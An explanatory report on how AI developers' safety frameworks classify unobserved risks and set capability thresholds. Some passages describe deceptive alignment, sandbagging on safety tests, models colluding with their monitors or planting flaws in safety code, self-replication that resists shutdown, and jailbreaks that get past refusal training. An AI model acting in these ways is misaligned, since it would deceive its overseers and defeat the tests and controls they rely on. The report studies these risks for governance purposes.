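# How AI developers' safety frameworks classify and set thresholds for risks not yet observed

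## What frontier safety frameworks are and what counts as an unobserved risk

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer names the severe harms its most advanced models might cause, defines how capable a model would have to be for each harm to become a real prospect, and commits to safeguards for models that reach that level. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most developers keep these documents for disasters and cover everyday problems such as bias and misinformation in other policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first of these frameworks, set the minimum harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it.

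When developers began writing these policies, they did not think any existing model had the dangerous capabilities the policies covered. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks in Google DeepMind's first version as "beyond the reach of present-day models". Anthropic loosely based its tiers on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and admitted that the analogy was awkward. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the higher AI tiers describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it".

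### Why developers began in 2023, and who has a framework now

The idea took shape at METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR advised several parties on such policies and helped Anthropic with its own, which came out on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the reasoning. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, Britain's AI Safety Institute asked the leading developers for their policies on "responsible capability scaling" ahead of the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Britain's technology ministry issued a list of good practices that October. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, later assessed Anthropic's policy against that list. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind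 published its framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit that month to write one, and four more joined them later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The promise was attractive partly because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Someone who expects a dangerous capability within a year or two will expect the promise to bring in strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the worry absurd will expect it to require little more than some testing. The promise is also one answer to what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. But the promise depends on the tests, and METR conceded in 2023 that the science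 was very new and that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists twelve developers that have a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR listed the same twelve in December 2025. No developer has joined the list since then, but the frameworks keep changing. Anthropic alone is on its ninth version, and the European Union and California now attach legal duties to the documents. METR's late-2025 index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows no framework for six companies that had promised one in Seoul: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

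### The if-then form

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) summarizes how a framework works: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. The level of capability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold.

A threat model describes how something an AI model can do could lead to a specific harm. For example, a model could stand in for an expert adviser to people who have some undergraduate biology and want to make a dangerous pathogen but lack the expertise, and many more of them could then succeed. Developers start from the harm and work backwards. Google DeepMind's staff study the paths to a severe harm and then identify the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in it. In the pathogen example, this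 is roughly the ability to guide a novice through the whole process.

Uplift is how much the model improves the novice's chances over the help available without it. OpenAI compares the model with the tools a person could use in 2021, and Anthropic in 2023 compared it with search engines and textbooks. A model that only recites a textbook provides no uplift by either baseline, even if its answers look alarming.

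To settle how much uplift a model gives, researchers would have to give one group of determined novices the model, basic equipment and the internet, give another group everything except the model, and count the weapons each group built. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory difficulties, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model over a chat channel, which shows at which steps advice helps most. Most of the testing that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024 was cheaper and consisted of asking the model biology and chemistry questions. These tests are informative mainly when the model does badly, because a model that fails easy questions is unlikely to give useful advice. A good score is weaker evidence, since the model may have memorised similar questions.

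Testers have to work hard at elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra training and tools to draw out the most a model can do. Otherwise, the test will underrate the model. Developers can also leave a buffer by putting safeguards in place when tests suggest that a capability is near, rather than waiting for proof that it has arrived.

Capability is different from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, so a model may be able to guide a novice and still refuse nearly every time. These refusals are evidence about propensity, but the model still has the capability, and a user can reach it with a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that gets around the training.

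A safeguard is any measure that keeps the capability from leading to the harm. Examples include refusal training and software that monitors conversations for signs of weapons work. Neither helps much against a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because whoever has the weights can undo the refusal training. The "then" half of the commitment therefore normally has one part about users and another about security. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, a developer that can meet neither part should not deploy or even store the model.

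When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card reporting the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. The card records how the developer applied the framework's standing rules to one model on one date.

In practice, some frameworks follow this form only loosely. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds (Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's did not) and eight set conditions for halting development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic, which wrote the strictest early version, has since dropped its commitment to pause.

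### Four ways for a risk to be unobserved

People who sort AI risks by the state of the evidence usually divide them into two groups. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for instance, separates crime, false information and failures of critical systems, which have already done damage, from catastrophic risks, whose triggers experts do not understand well. It recommends containing frequent harms quickly, and setting tests and thresholds in advance where the damage would be hard to reverse. This is sensible, but it does not distinguish between different kinds of unobserved risk.

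The term "unobserved risk" covers at least four situations. In the first, a model has shown the capability but the harm has not happened. In the second, the capability can be measured but no model has shown it. In the third, researchers have no good way to measure the capability or the propensity. In the fourth, nobody has identified the risk. This classification is the report's own, not any developer's, and a risk can move from one situation to another as evidence comes in.

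The example of a novice making a pathogen comes closest to a capability already shown. METR wrote in December 2025 that current language models can give detailed advice relevant to making a biological weapon, but it described the major danger as a future one. The models' ability to give this advice doesn't show that a novice could use it to produce a weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests, though they had not demonstrated meaningful help to novices, could not rule it out.

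Once a capability has been demonstrated, more tests of the model add less and less. The open questions are about the world: how many people would try, at which step they would fail, how much damage a success would do. In principle a developer can then set a risk threshold, a limit on expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm for each route of attack as

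$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. For cyberattacks the sum can at least begin, because criminals already do this kind of damage and economists can estimate it, at around $500 billion a year with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, as they acknowledge. For biological weapons they applied the same formula and concluded that the evidence is too thin to support any number. So the kind of threshold that suits a demonstrated capability best is easiest to write where there is a record of similar harm, and the catastrophes at the centre of these frameworks mostly lack one.

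In 2023, autonomous replication, in which a model gathers money and computing power and copies itself from machine to machine, was a clear example of a capability that testers could measure but no model had shown. Anthropic listed tasks that such a model would have to complete and set the threshold at success on half of them overall. A model would count if it could reach that threshold after further elicitation work costing less than 1 percent as much as its training. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, did not appear to present a significant risk of autonomous replication.

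Here the natural threshold is a test result, and the evidence to ask for is that testers seriously tried to make the model pass. The main weakness is that test conditions differ from real ones. Anthropic's tasks measured what a model could do if no human stepped in to stop it, and the company noted that human intervention limits the risk considerably.

An unobserved risk can seem speculative and still have a well-developed test. The Federation of American Scientists described model autonomy as "more speculative" than weapons and cyber risks, yet it called Anthropic's procedures for testing autonomy "impressively detailed" and said the company's procedures for misuse, including bioweapons, were much less well defined.

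Deceptive alignment is the standard example of something researchers cannot yet measure well. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want when they are watching and pursues conflicting aims of its own when they are not. It may therefore pass the same tests as an honest model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

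How much a clean test result should lower the estimated risk depends on how often the test would catch the dangerous trait. In an invented example, a developer puts the chance that a model has the trait at 10 percent and uses a test that never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the test catches the trait 90 percent of the time, but only to about 9 percent if it catches the trait 10 percent of the time. A reader who sees only that the test found nothing cannot tell whether the result is strong evidence or almost worthless.

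A test score is therefore a bad threshold for deception. The developer needs other evidence, such as how the model behaves in real use or signs from inside the network, and can tie safeguards to an ability that a model would need to deceive successfully and that testers can detect. It can also leave the threshold undefined and say so. Anthropic did that for cyberattacks, which are far easier to test for than deception. Until February 2026, its policy listed them with a note, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present".

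A framework can't give an example of a risk no one has identified, but it can include a placeholder. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to track "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". Testers can't target such risks directly, but a developer can search broadly, through incident reports and open-ended probing of new models, and commit to doing so at set times. The Federation of American Scientists thought that any jump in capability might bring an unknown risk, which suggests a trigger based on general progress rather than a particular danger. Naver, the South Korean internet company, had a similar trigger in 2024, when it aimed to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. The stated purpose was to guard against loss of control, but a rise of that size would have prompted an assessment whatever the new danger turned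 out to be. By Zhu's reading of the two versions, Naver replaced that trigger in July 2026 with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

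## How a risk gets onto a developer's list

A developer has to decide which dangers to watch for before it can write a threshold or design a test. OpenAI has set out its rules for this decision more explicitly than Google DeepMind or Anthropic has. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company sets thresholds for it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. It was still using the framework's ratings that November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

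### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment. Its staff combine their own research with advice from academics, outside specialists, industry bodies and the US government, and they take legal requirements into account. If they conclude that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI may place it in one of two classes. The more demanding class is the Tracked Category, which comes with thresholds, regular tests and safeguards. To qualify, the capability must create a risk that is:

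- plausible: someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm in this area;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm";
- severe: a plausible threat model in this area ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools available in 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost;
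- instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says it drew these criteria partly from Meta's framework. It judges that three areas currently meet them: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable).

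None of the five criteria requires the harm to have happened or any model to have shown the capability. OpenAI notes that a developer may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". The plausibility criterion is also quite easy to meet, because it requires someone to describe a path to the harm but not to estimate how likely that path is. A risk that sounds like science fiction can qualify if the path is coherent and the risk meets the other four criteria.

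### What happens to a risk that fails

A risk that fails a criterion can still become a Research Category if it has the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI lists five:

- Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack;
- Sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions, so that the tests mislead;
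- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, acquires resources and commits crimes that together amount to severe harm;
- Undermining Safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it or planting flaws in safety code;
- Nuclear and Radiological, the ability to help someone create a radiological threat, or to help them develop or obtain a nuclear one without detection.

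OpenAI gives two reasons for having this class. Some capabilities need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm, but could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on for its Tracked Categories.

OpenAI doesn't say which reason applies to which category, but most are easy to place. Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards belong under the second reason. A model that deliberately fails a biology test, for example, doesn't hurt anyone directly, but its developer may then release it without the safeguards it needs. Replication belongs under the first reason, since OpenAI says the threat model for it is not yet mature. Long-range Autonomy fits both. OpenAI also calls the threat model for this category immature, and the ability matters largely because it would let a model carry out an attack that would otherwise need a human in charge.

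OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study the risk from nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary expertise is classified and the law restricts both the information and the equipment. The label "Research Category" therefore covers a danger that researchers don't yet understand well, a danger that governments understand but keep secret, and behaviours that would spoil the tests for other dangers, and readers can't tell from the label alone which of these applies.

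A developer can also remove a risk from its framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not name the criterion they failed. It cited its definition of severe harm, which suggests that they failed on severity, and added that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures the company uses instead: rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

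The revision divided safety and security experts, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised the clearer categories and the greater attention to replication and evasion of safeguards. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected to the removal of persuasion, especially because OpenAI did not keep it even as a Research Category. The essay accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. I think this objection is hard to answer from OpenAI's own text. Research Categories exist for risks that fail the criteria, so failing the criteria is not enough to exclude persuasion from them. OpenAI would also have to hold that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, or that its other policies deal with it well enough.

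### Three risks put to the criteria

Help with a known pathogen meets all five criteria. The path to harm is familiar, with a novice using the model's help to make a weapon, and an attack could kill thousands of people. OpenAI has tests that cover five stages of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The link between test results and harm is looser than the word "measurable" might suggest, because a novice may be unable to act on good advice. The deaths would be irreversible, which meets the last criterion.

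The risk of a novice making a weapon from a known pathogen is hard to fit under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, since experts could work with such pathogens long before 2021. It qualifies because OpenAI also counts an outcome as new when a new kind of actor, in this case a novice, can bring it about. Without that clause, OpenAI would have to exclude the example that developers use most often to explain the purpose of their frameworks.

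Autonomous replication is harder to classify. It is net new because no program in 2021 could do it, and it could be irremediable if the copies spread to more machines than anyone could find. Testers can also measure many of the skills involved, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its list of tasks.

OpenAI's definition of self-replication risk leaves out harm that depends on a capability in one of the Tracked Categories, so a self-copying model that builds a bioweapon or launches a major cyberattack counts under those categories instead. That leaves something like fraud or theft on an enormous scale, and OpenAI doesn't think the threat model for how replication would lead to such severe harm is mature enough yet. Without a worked-out path to harm, a test can show that a model is able to copy itself but not how close that brings anyone to a disaster. A test of copying alone therefore doesn't meet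 OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires tests that track the potential for harm. If the work on this category succeeds, OpenAI says it will convert it to a Tracked Category.

A final example is a slow loss of human control over institutions. Ministries, courts, banks and newspapers could hand more and more decisions to AI systems over twenty years, with each step saving money and working well enough. By the end, few people would understand how the decisions were made, and it would no longer be practical to return them to humans.

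This risk fits some of the criteria well. One can describe the path to the harm, and it depends on AI that did not exist in 2021. The harm would be slow, but the criteria require only that it be either instantaneous or irremediable, and this one might be impossible to undo once complete.

But it does not meet the measurability criterion. No test of a single model before release could show how heavily institutions will come to rely on AI over two decades, because that depends on other companies' models and on what the institutions choose to do. Researchers could track this reliance, but they would be measuring society, and OpenAI requires an evaluation of capabilities.

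It is also doubtful that this risk meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Citizens who lost all real influence over their government but stayed healthy and rich would not have suffered severe harm by this definition. Research Categories also require the potential for severe harm, so the risk could qualify as neither a Tracked nor a Research Category and fall outside the framework, as persuasion did.

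### Why require that a risk be measurable?

Four of the criteria describe the danger, while measurability depends on what testers can do. A risk can fail this criterion because the science is young or because governments keep the relevant knowledge secret. It can also start to meet the criterion once somebody designs a good test, even if no model has changed.

OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons among its Research Categories, while Google DeepMind puts them under the same threshold as biological and chemical weapons, though the two companies presumably agree about what a nuclear weapon does. Some of OpenAI's reasons for its classification concern the danger itself, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Another reason is secrecy, which makes the risk harder to study but does not reduce it.

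There is still a good case for the requirement, because a developer can't be held to a threshold that nobody can test. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a report, which an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews before recommending what to do. Without a test, the committee would have no results to review. OpenAI could say after every release that the threshold hadn't been crossed, and no outsider could prove otherwise, so listing the risk would reassure people without committing the company to anything.

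Thresholds for the risks developers already list are often too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and the researchers concluded that outsiders have trouble determining whether a company has kept its commitments. Adding more untestable risks to these lists would make commitments even harder to check.

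The argument assumes, though, that a developer has to act only once a test shows that a capability is present. A developer can instead require itself to act unless it can show that the capability is absent. A poor test then makes the rule stricter, because the developer can rule out less. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both written thresholds of this kind.

### How Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta choose

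In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google DeepMind starts from a severe harm and works back along "the main foreseeable paths" to it. The minimal set of capabilities it arrives at becomes a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The company has chosen four areas where its early research suggests that serious risks are most likely: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for machine learning research and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The framework does not require a risk to be measurable, and it gives no rule for deciding which paths count as main, although that choice affects which capabilities become CCLs.

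Google includes its version of "net new" in its thresholds. Its misuse levels count only the harm a model adds to what people could do without generative AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this baseline stays fixed as models improve, so a risk doesn't drop off the list merely because many models can now contribute to it.

Google DeepMind labels its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google says that it may change the threshold substantially, and that research on manipulation as a severe risk is only beginning. But it recommends the same security level for this threshold as for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

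Google and OpenAI both think that much of the defence against manipulation has to come from society. OpenAI gave this as one reason for dropping persuasion from its framework. Google kept manipulation in its framework, but cited this and the slower pace of the harm as reasons against more expensive security.

Google also has a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a CCL. OpenAI uses "tracked" differently, for the class of risks it watches most closely. One TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model should therefore count as having reached the level if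 Google's tests are too weak to rule this out. OpenAI puts much the same abilities in its Research Categories, where they have no thresholds of their own.

Anthropic presents its thresholds without a list of admission criteria. Version 3.1 of its policy, also from April 2026, has four: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and automated research in key fields. The sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Such systems need only be plausibly able to carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic then wants the developer to make a strong argument that they will not do so.

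Anthropic adds that if a developer first has to make this argument when the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can start out simple and rest mainly on what the model is unable to do. This statement is conditional, and it appears among recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall level of risk. It expects to satisfy the industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee it.

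Even so, Anthropic's wording would cover risks that OpenAI's criteria exclude from the tracked class, because it doesn't require a test that tracks the harm. It also includes people's reliance on a system as a factor, which brings it closer to the slow loss of control in the example above. Anthropic says the sabotage threshold may eventually apply to systems in government, but it still concerns sabotage, and institutions could give up control gradually without any system sabotaging anything.

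A drawback of this approach is that somebody has to judge the argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a risk assessment good, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide. Until they do, a developer can continue if it finds its own argument convincing.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Taken literally, this is narrower than OpenAI's "net new" criterion. If two companies release models that can each guide a novice through making a pathogen, neither model uniquely enables the attack, although both make it easier. Under OpenAI's criterion, the risk would still be net new, because OpenAI compares it with a world without frontier AI.

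### Which frameworks cover which risks

OpenAI has a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The list has four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold for severity.

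OpenAI therefore includes manipulation on only one of its two lists. It has defined capability levels for the other three categories but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Loss of control has levels, but OpenAI calls these exploratory too, except those for self-improvement.

The table compares how developers' frameworks cover three risks that they label very differently. For Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta, it uses the 2025 editions, which may have been revised since.

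| Framework | Loss of control | Manipulation | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Spread over several Research Categories | Removed | Tracked Category ("AI Self-improvement") |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, undated | Listed; levels "exploratory" | Listed; "exploratory", no levels | Part of loss of control; not exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | TCL for stealth and situational awareness | CCL, "exploratory" | Two CCLs |
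| Anthropic, April 2026 | "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" | No threshold | "Automated R&D in key domains" |
| Meta, February 2025 | No category | No category | No category |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Loss of control" | No separate category | No separate category |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | No separate category | No category | Part of "advanced autonomy" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | No separate category | No category | "Automated AI R&D" |

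AI research automation has the widest coverage, and no developer in the table marks it as provisional. Ease of measurement seems to influence what developers list, even where they have no formal criterion for it. Manipulation is at least as familiar a danger, but developers can observe research automation in their own work. Google DeepMind says it may use information about how far AI has sped up its own research, and doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. Anthropic plans to focus its evaluations on AI research partly because other fields are harder to assess.

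Developers mostly divide loss of control into separate categories for stealth, sabotage, replication and evasion of safeguards, each of which describes something a model might do. This makes the risk easier to study, but a danger that arises from many systems and institutions together has no obvious category.

### Risks nobody has named

A risk that no one has identified cannot meet any of these tests, so a developer can only promise to keep looking. OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, when it included a workstream to track unknown categories of risk, or "unknown unknowns", among the five key elements of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

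OpenAI did not carry this over as a separate workstream in the main text of the 2025 version. It relies instead on the holistic assessment, and says it will review the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. A good assessment might well find a new danger, but a review of existing categories starts from dangers already identified, and OpenAI sets no interval for it. Its compliance document has a firmer schedule, with an assessment at least every twelve months that considers new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Google DeepMind also promises a review at least once a year, and says it continues to look for further areas of risk as part of its broader research.

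These promises matter because a developer can apply its framework to a model without checking for dangers missing from its list. OpenAI applies its framework to releases with a plausible chance of reaching one of its existing thresholds. Google deems a model acceptable if it reaches none of its capability levels. Its reasoning, which holds only if the list is complete, is that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a serious harm.

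Most companies scored near zero on identifying previously unknown risks when Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks. They found that developers concentrate on fixed categories and don't define a process for detecting new threats. The median score for risk identification as a whole, which also includes the handling of known risks, was 16 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every point would have scored 47 percent. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company that searched for new risks but didn't document the search would have scored badly. Their assessment also predates the 2026 editions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks.

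Thresholds for AI research automation offer some indirect protection against unforeseen risks. OpenAI warns that much faster research could create new risks more quickly than it could identify and address them with its current oversight. Anthropic expects that the other threats on its list, "and more", could then develop very quickly. A developer that tracks the pace of research can prepare for a period when surprises are more likely without having to guess what they will be. This protection fails if the new danger comes from a model that doesn't speed up research, or if it emerges while research is still moving at its usual pace.

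## How thresholds are written for harms that have never happened

After listing a risk, a developer has to decide how capable a model must be before the risk requires a response. Engineers in older industries can set such limits by studying accidents, but AI developers have no record of AI-caused catastrophes. They instead imagine a disaster and reason backwards from it to a test score.

### From a disaster to a test score

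The starting point is a severity floor, the smallest harm that a framework covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the floor at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set the floor high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That reason doesn't explain why the floor is thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands.

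Staff then write a threat model describing how a harm of that size could happen. For biological weapons, OpenAI imagines terrorists without state backing who use known pathogens. Its typical attacker is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A threshold written for trained virologists would be much higher, because they already know most of what a mediocre model could explain. With no history of AI-assisted attacks to show which attacker is more likely, OpenAI relies on its own research and on experts inside and outside the company.

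Developers next identify the lowest capability that would make the threat model work. For novices, OpenAI chose "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. To set such a threshold, staff must judge what stops novices now. A model that explains the procedure well removes the obstacle if novices lack knowledge, but changes little if they lack practical skill or can't buy the materials. In that case, a threshold based on good explanations is too low.

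Developers can't test a threshold worded like this directly, so they use proxy tests. For example, they might ask a model to diagnose failed laboratory procedures, because experts think that anyone who can do this could also coach a beginner. If the experts are wrong, the test measures how well the model diagnoses failures but not whether it can coach a beginner.

Finally, the developer picks a score that serves as a warning. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds". Google DeepMind designs its "alert thresholds" to go off if a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. The distance between the alert and the level is the safety buffer.

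Suppose that staff expect a model at the critical level to score 80 on some test, that scores have been rising by 5 points a month, and that staff run a full assessment every four months. They then have to set the alert at 60 or lower. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, they must lower the alert to 40 or run the assessments twice as often. Google says it may adjust its alerts or test more frequently when progress speeds up. If no model has yet reached the critical level, the 80 is a guess. If the true figure is 70, an alert at 60 leaves a buffer of only 10 points instead of 20.

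### How bad is "severe"?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower floor of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the other floor is 40 times higher in deaths and 200 times higher in dollars. The lower floor would presumably come with lower capability thresholds, since a weaker model could help cause a smaller disaster.

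OpenAI describes the upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons in almost the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*, including the references to a novice and the comparison with 2021. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks also match closely. OpenAI added a tier below these, but for weapons it covers models that give novices little help beyond what they could find with a search engine. The severity floor therefore seems to have little influence on OpenAI's thresholds, which depend far more on the choice of attacker and task.

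The *Preparedness Framework* also doesn't specify a period over which to add up the damage. Anterola and colleagues used an estimate that criminals already cause about $500 billion of damage a year through cyberattacks. A model that increased this by 40 percent would add $200 billion in a year without any single large attack. OpenAI appears to have this kind of harm in mind at its "High" level for cybersecurity, which addresses the volume of existing attacks. The figures in its other framework apply to single incidents, and most of these attacks would be too small to reach them.

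Google sets Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" risks and Critical Capability Levels for "severe" ones, but where it introduces these levels, it doesn't define either word by a number of deaths or a sum of money. It requires a safety case for a model at a critical level but not for one at a tracked level. Google sets both kinds of level for weapons, but only critical levels for cyberattacks and manipulation.

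Anthropic used figures to define "catastrophic" in 2023 but now uses the word in its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons comes closest to a measure, requiring the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The lack of a figure leaves room for judgement in cases that a number would handle badly, such as a coup with few deaths, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that a risk was large enough to count.

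### Compared with what?

An uplift threshold also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 6 percent chance with the best model already on the market, and a 7 percent chance with a developer's new model. The new model makes success seven times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but adds only one percentage point to the chance of success with the best model on the market.

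OpenAI's baseline of 2021 and Google's baseline of a world without generative AI are close but not identical. Google's baseline includes a laboratory device that went on sale in 2024, but OpenAI's does not. If the device by itself makes weapons easier to produce, OpenAI could attribute some of that effect to the model.

At a later stage, when Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may well be true of each release taken separately, but if ten companies in turn each add one percentage point to the novice's chances, the total rises by ten points even though each company can call its own contribution small. Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure risk relative to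 competitors could collectively weaken their standards.

A fixed baseline avoids this drift, but a developer that holds back a model because of a comparison with a 2021 baseline may prevent very little harm if anyone can download an equally capable one. A fixed baseline is useful for tracking how dangerous AI has become, but judging what one company's decision would change requires a comparison with what is already on the market.

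### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's "High" level is for models that would significantly increase existing dangers. Its "Critical" level covers new kinds of danger with "no ready precedent". Read literally, the "Critical" definition rules out the usual evidence, because a developer can't estimate how often something happens if nothing like it has happened before.

OpenAI defines its threshold by the tasks a model can do. In biology, a model is at the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new agent comparable to those in the highest-priority class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also qualifies if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. Scientists may have known about a regulated agent for a century, so when a model makes one, only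 the method is unprecedented.

To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a model has to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, less than seventeen months after publishing the threshold, that its model Astra had met it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level.

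The general definition is awkward after Astra because Astra would be a precedent for a second model with the same ability. The task descriptions don't have this problem, which is a good reason to treat them as the real thresholds. OpenAI may change both when it revises the framework.

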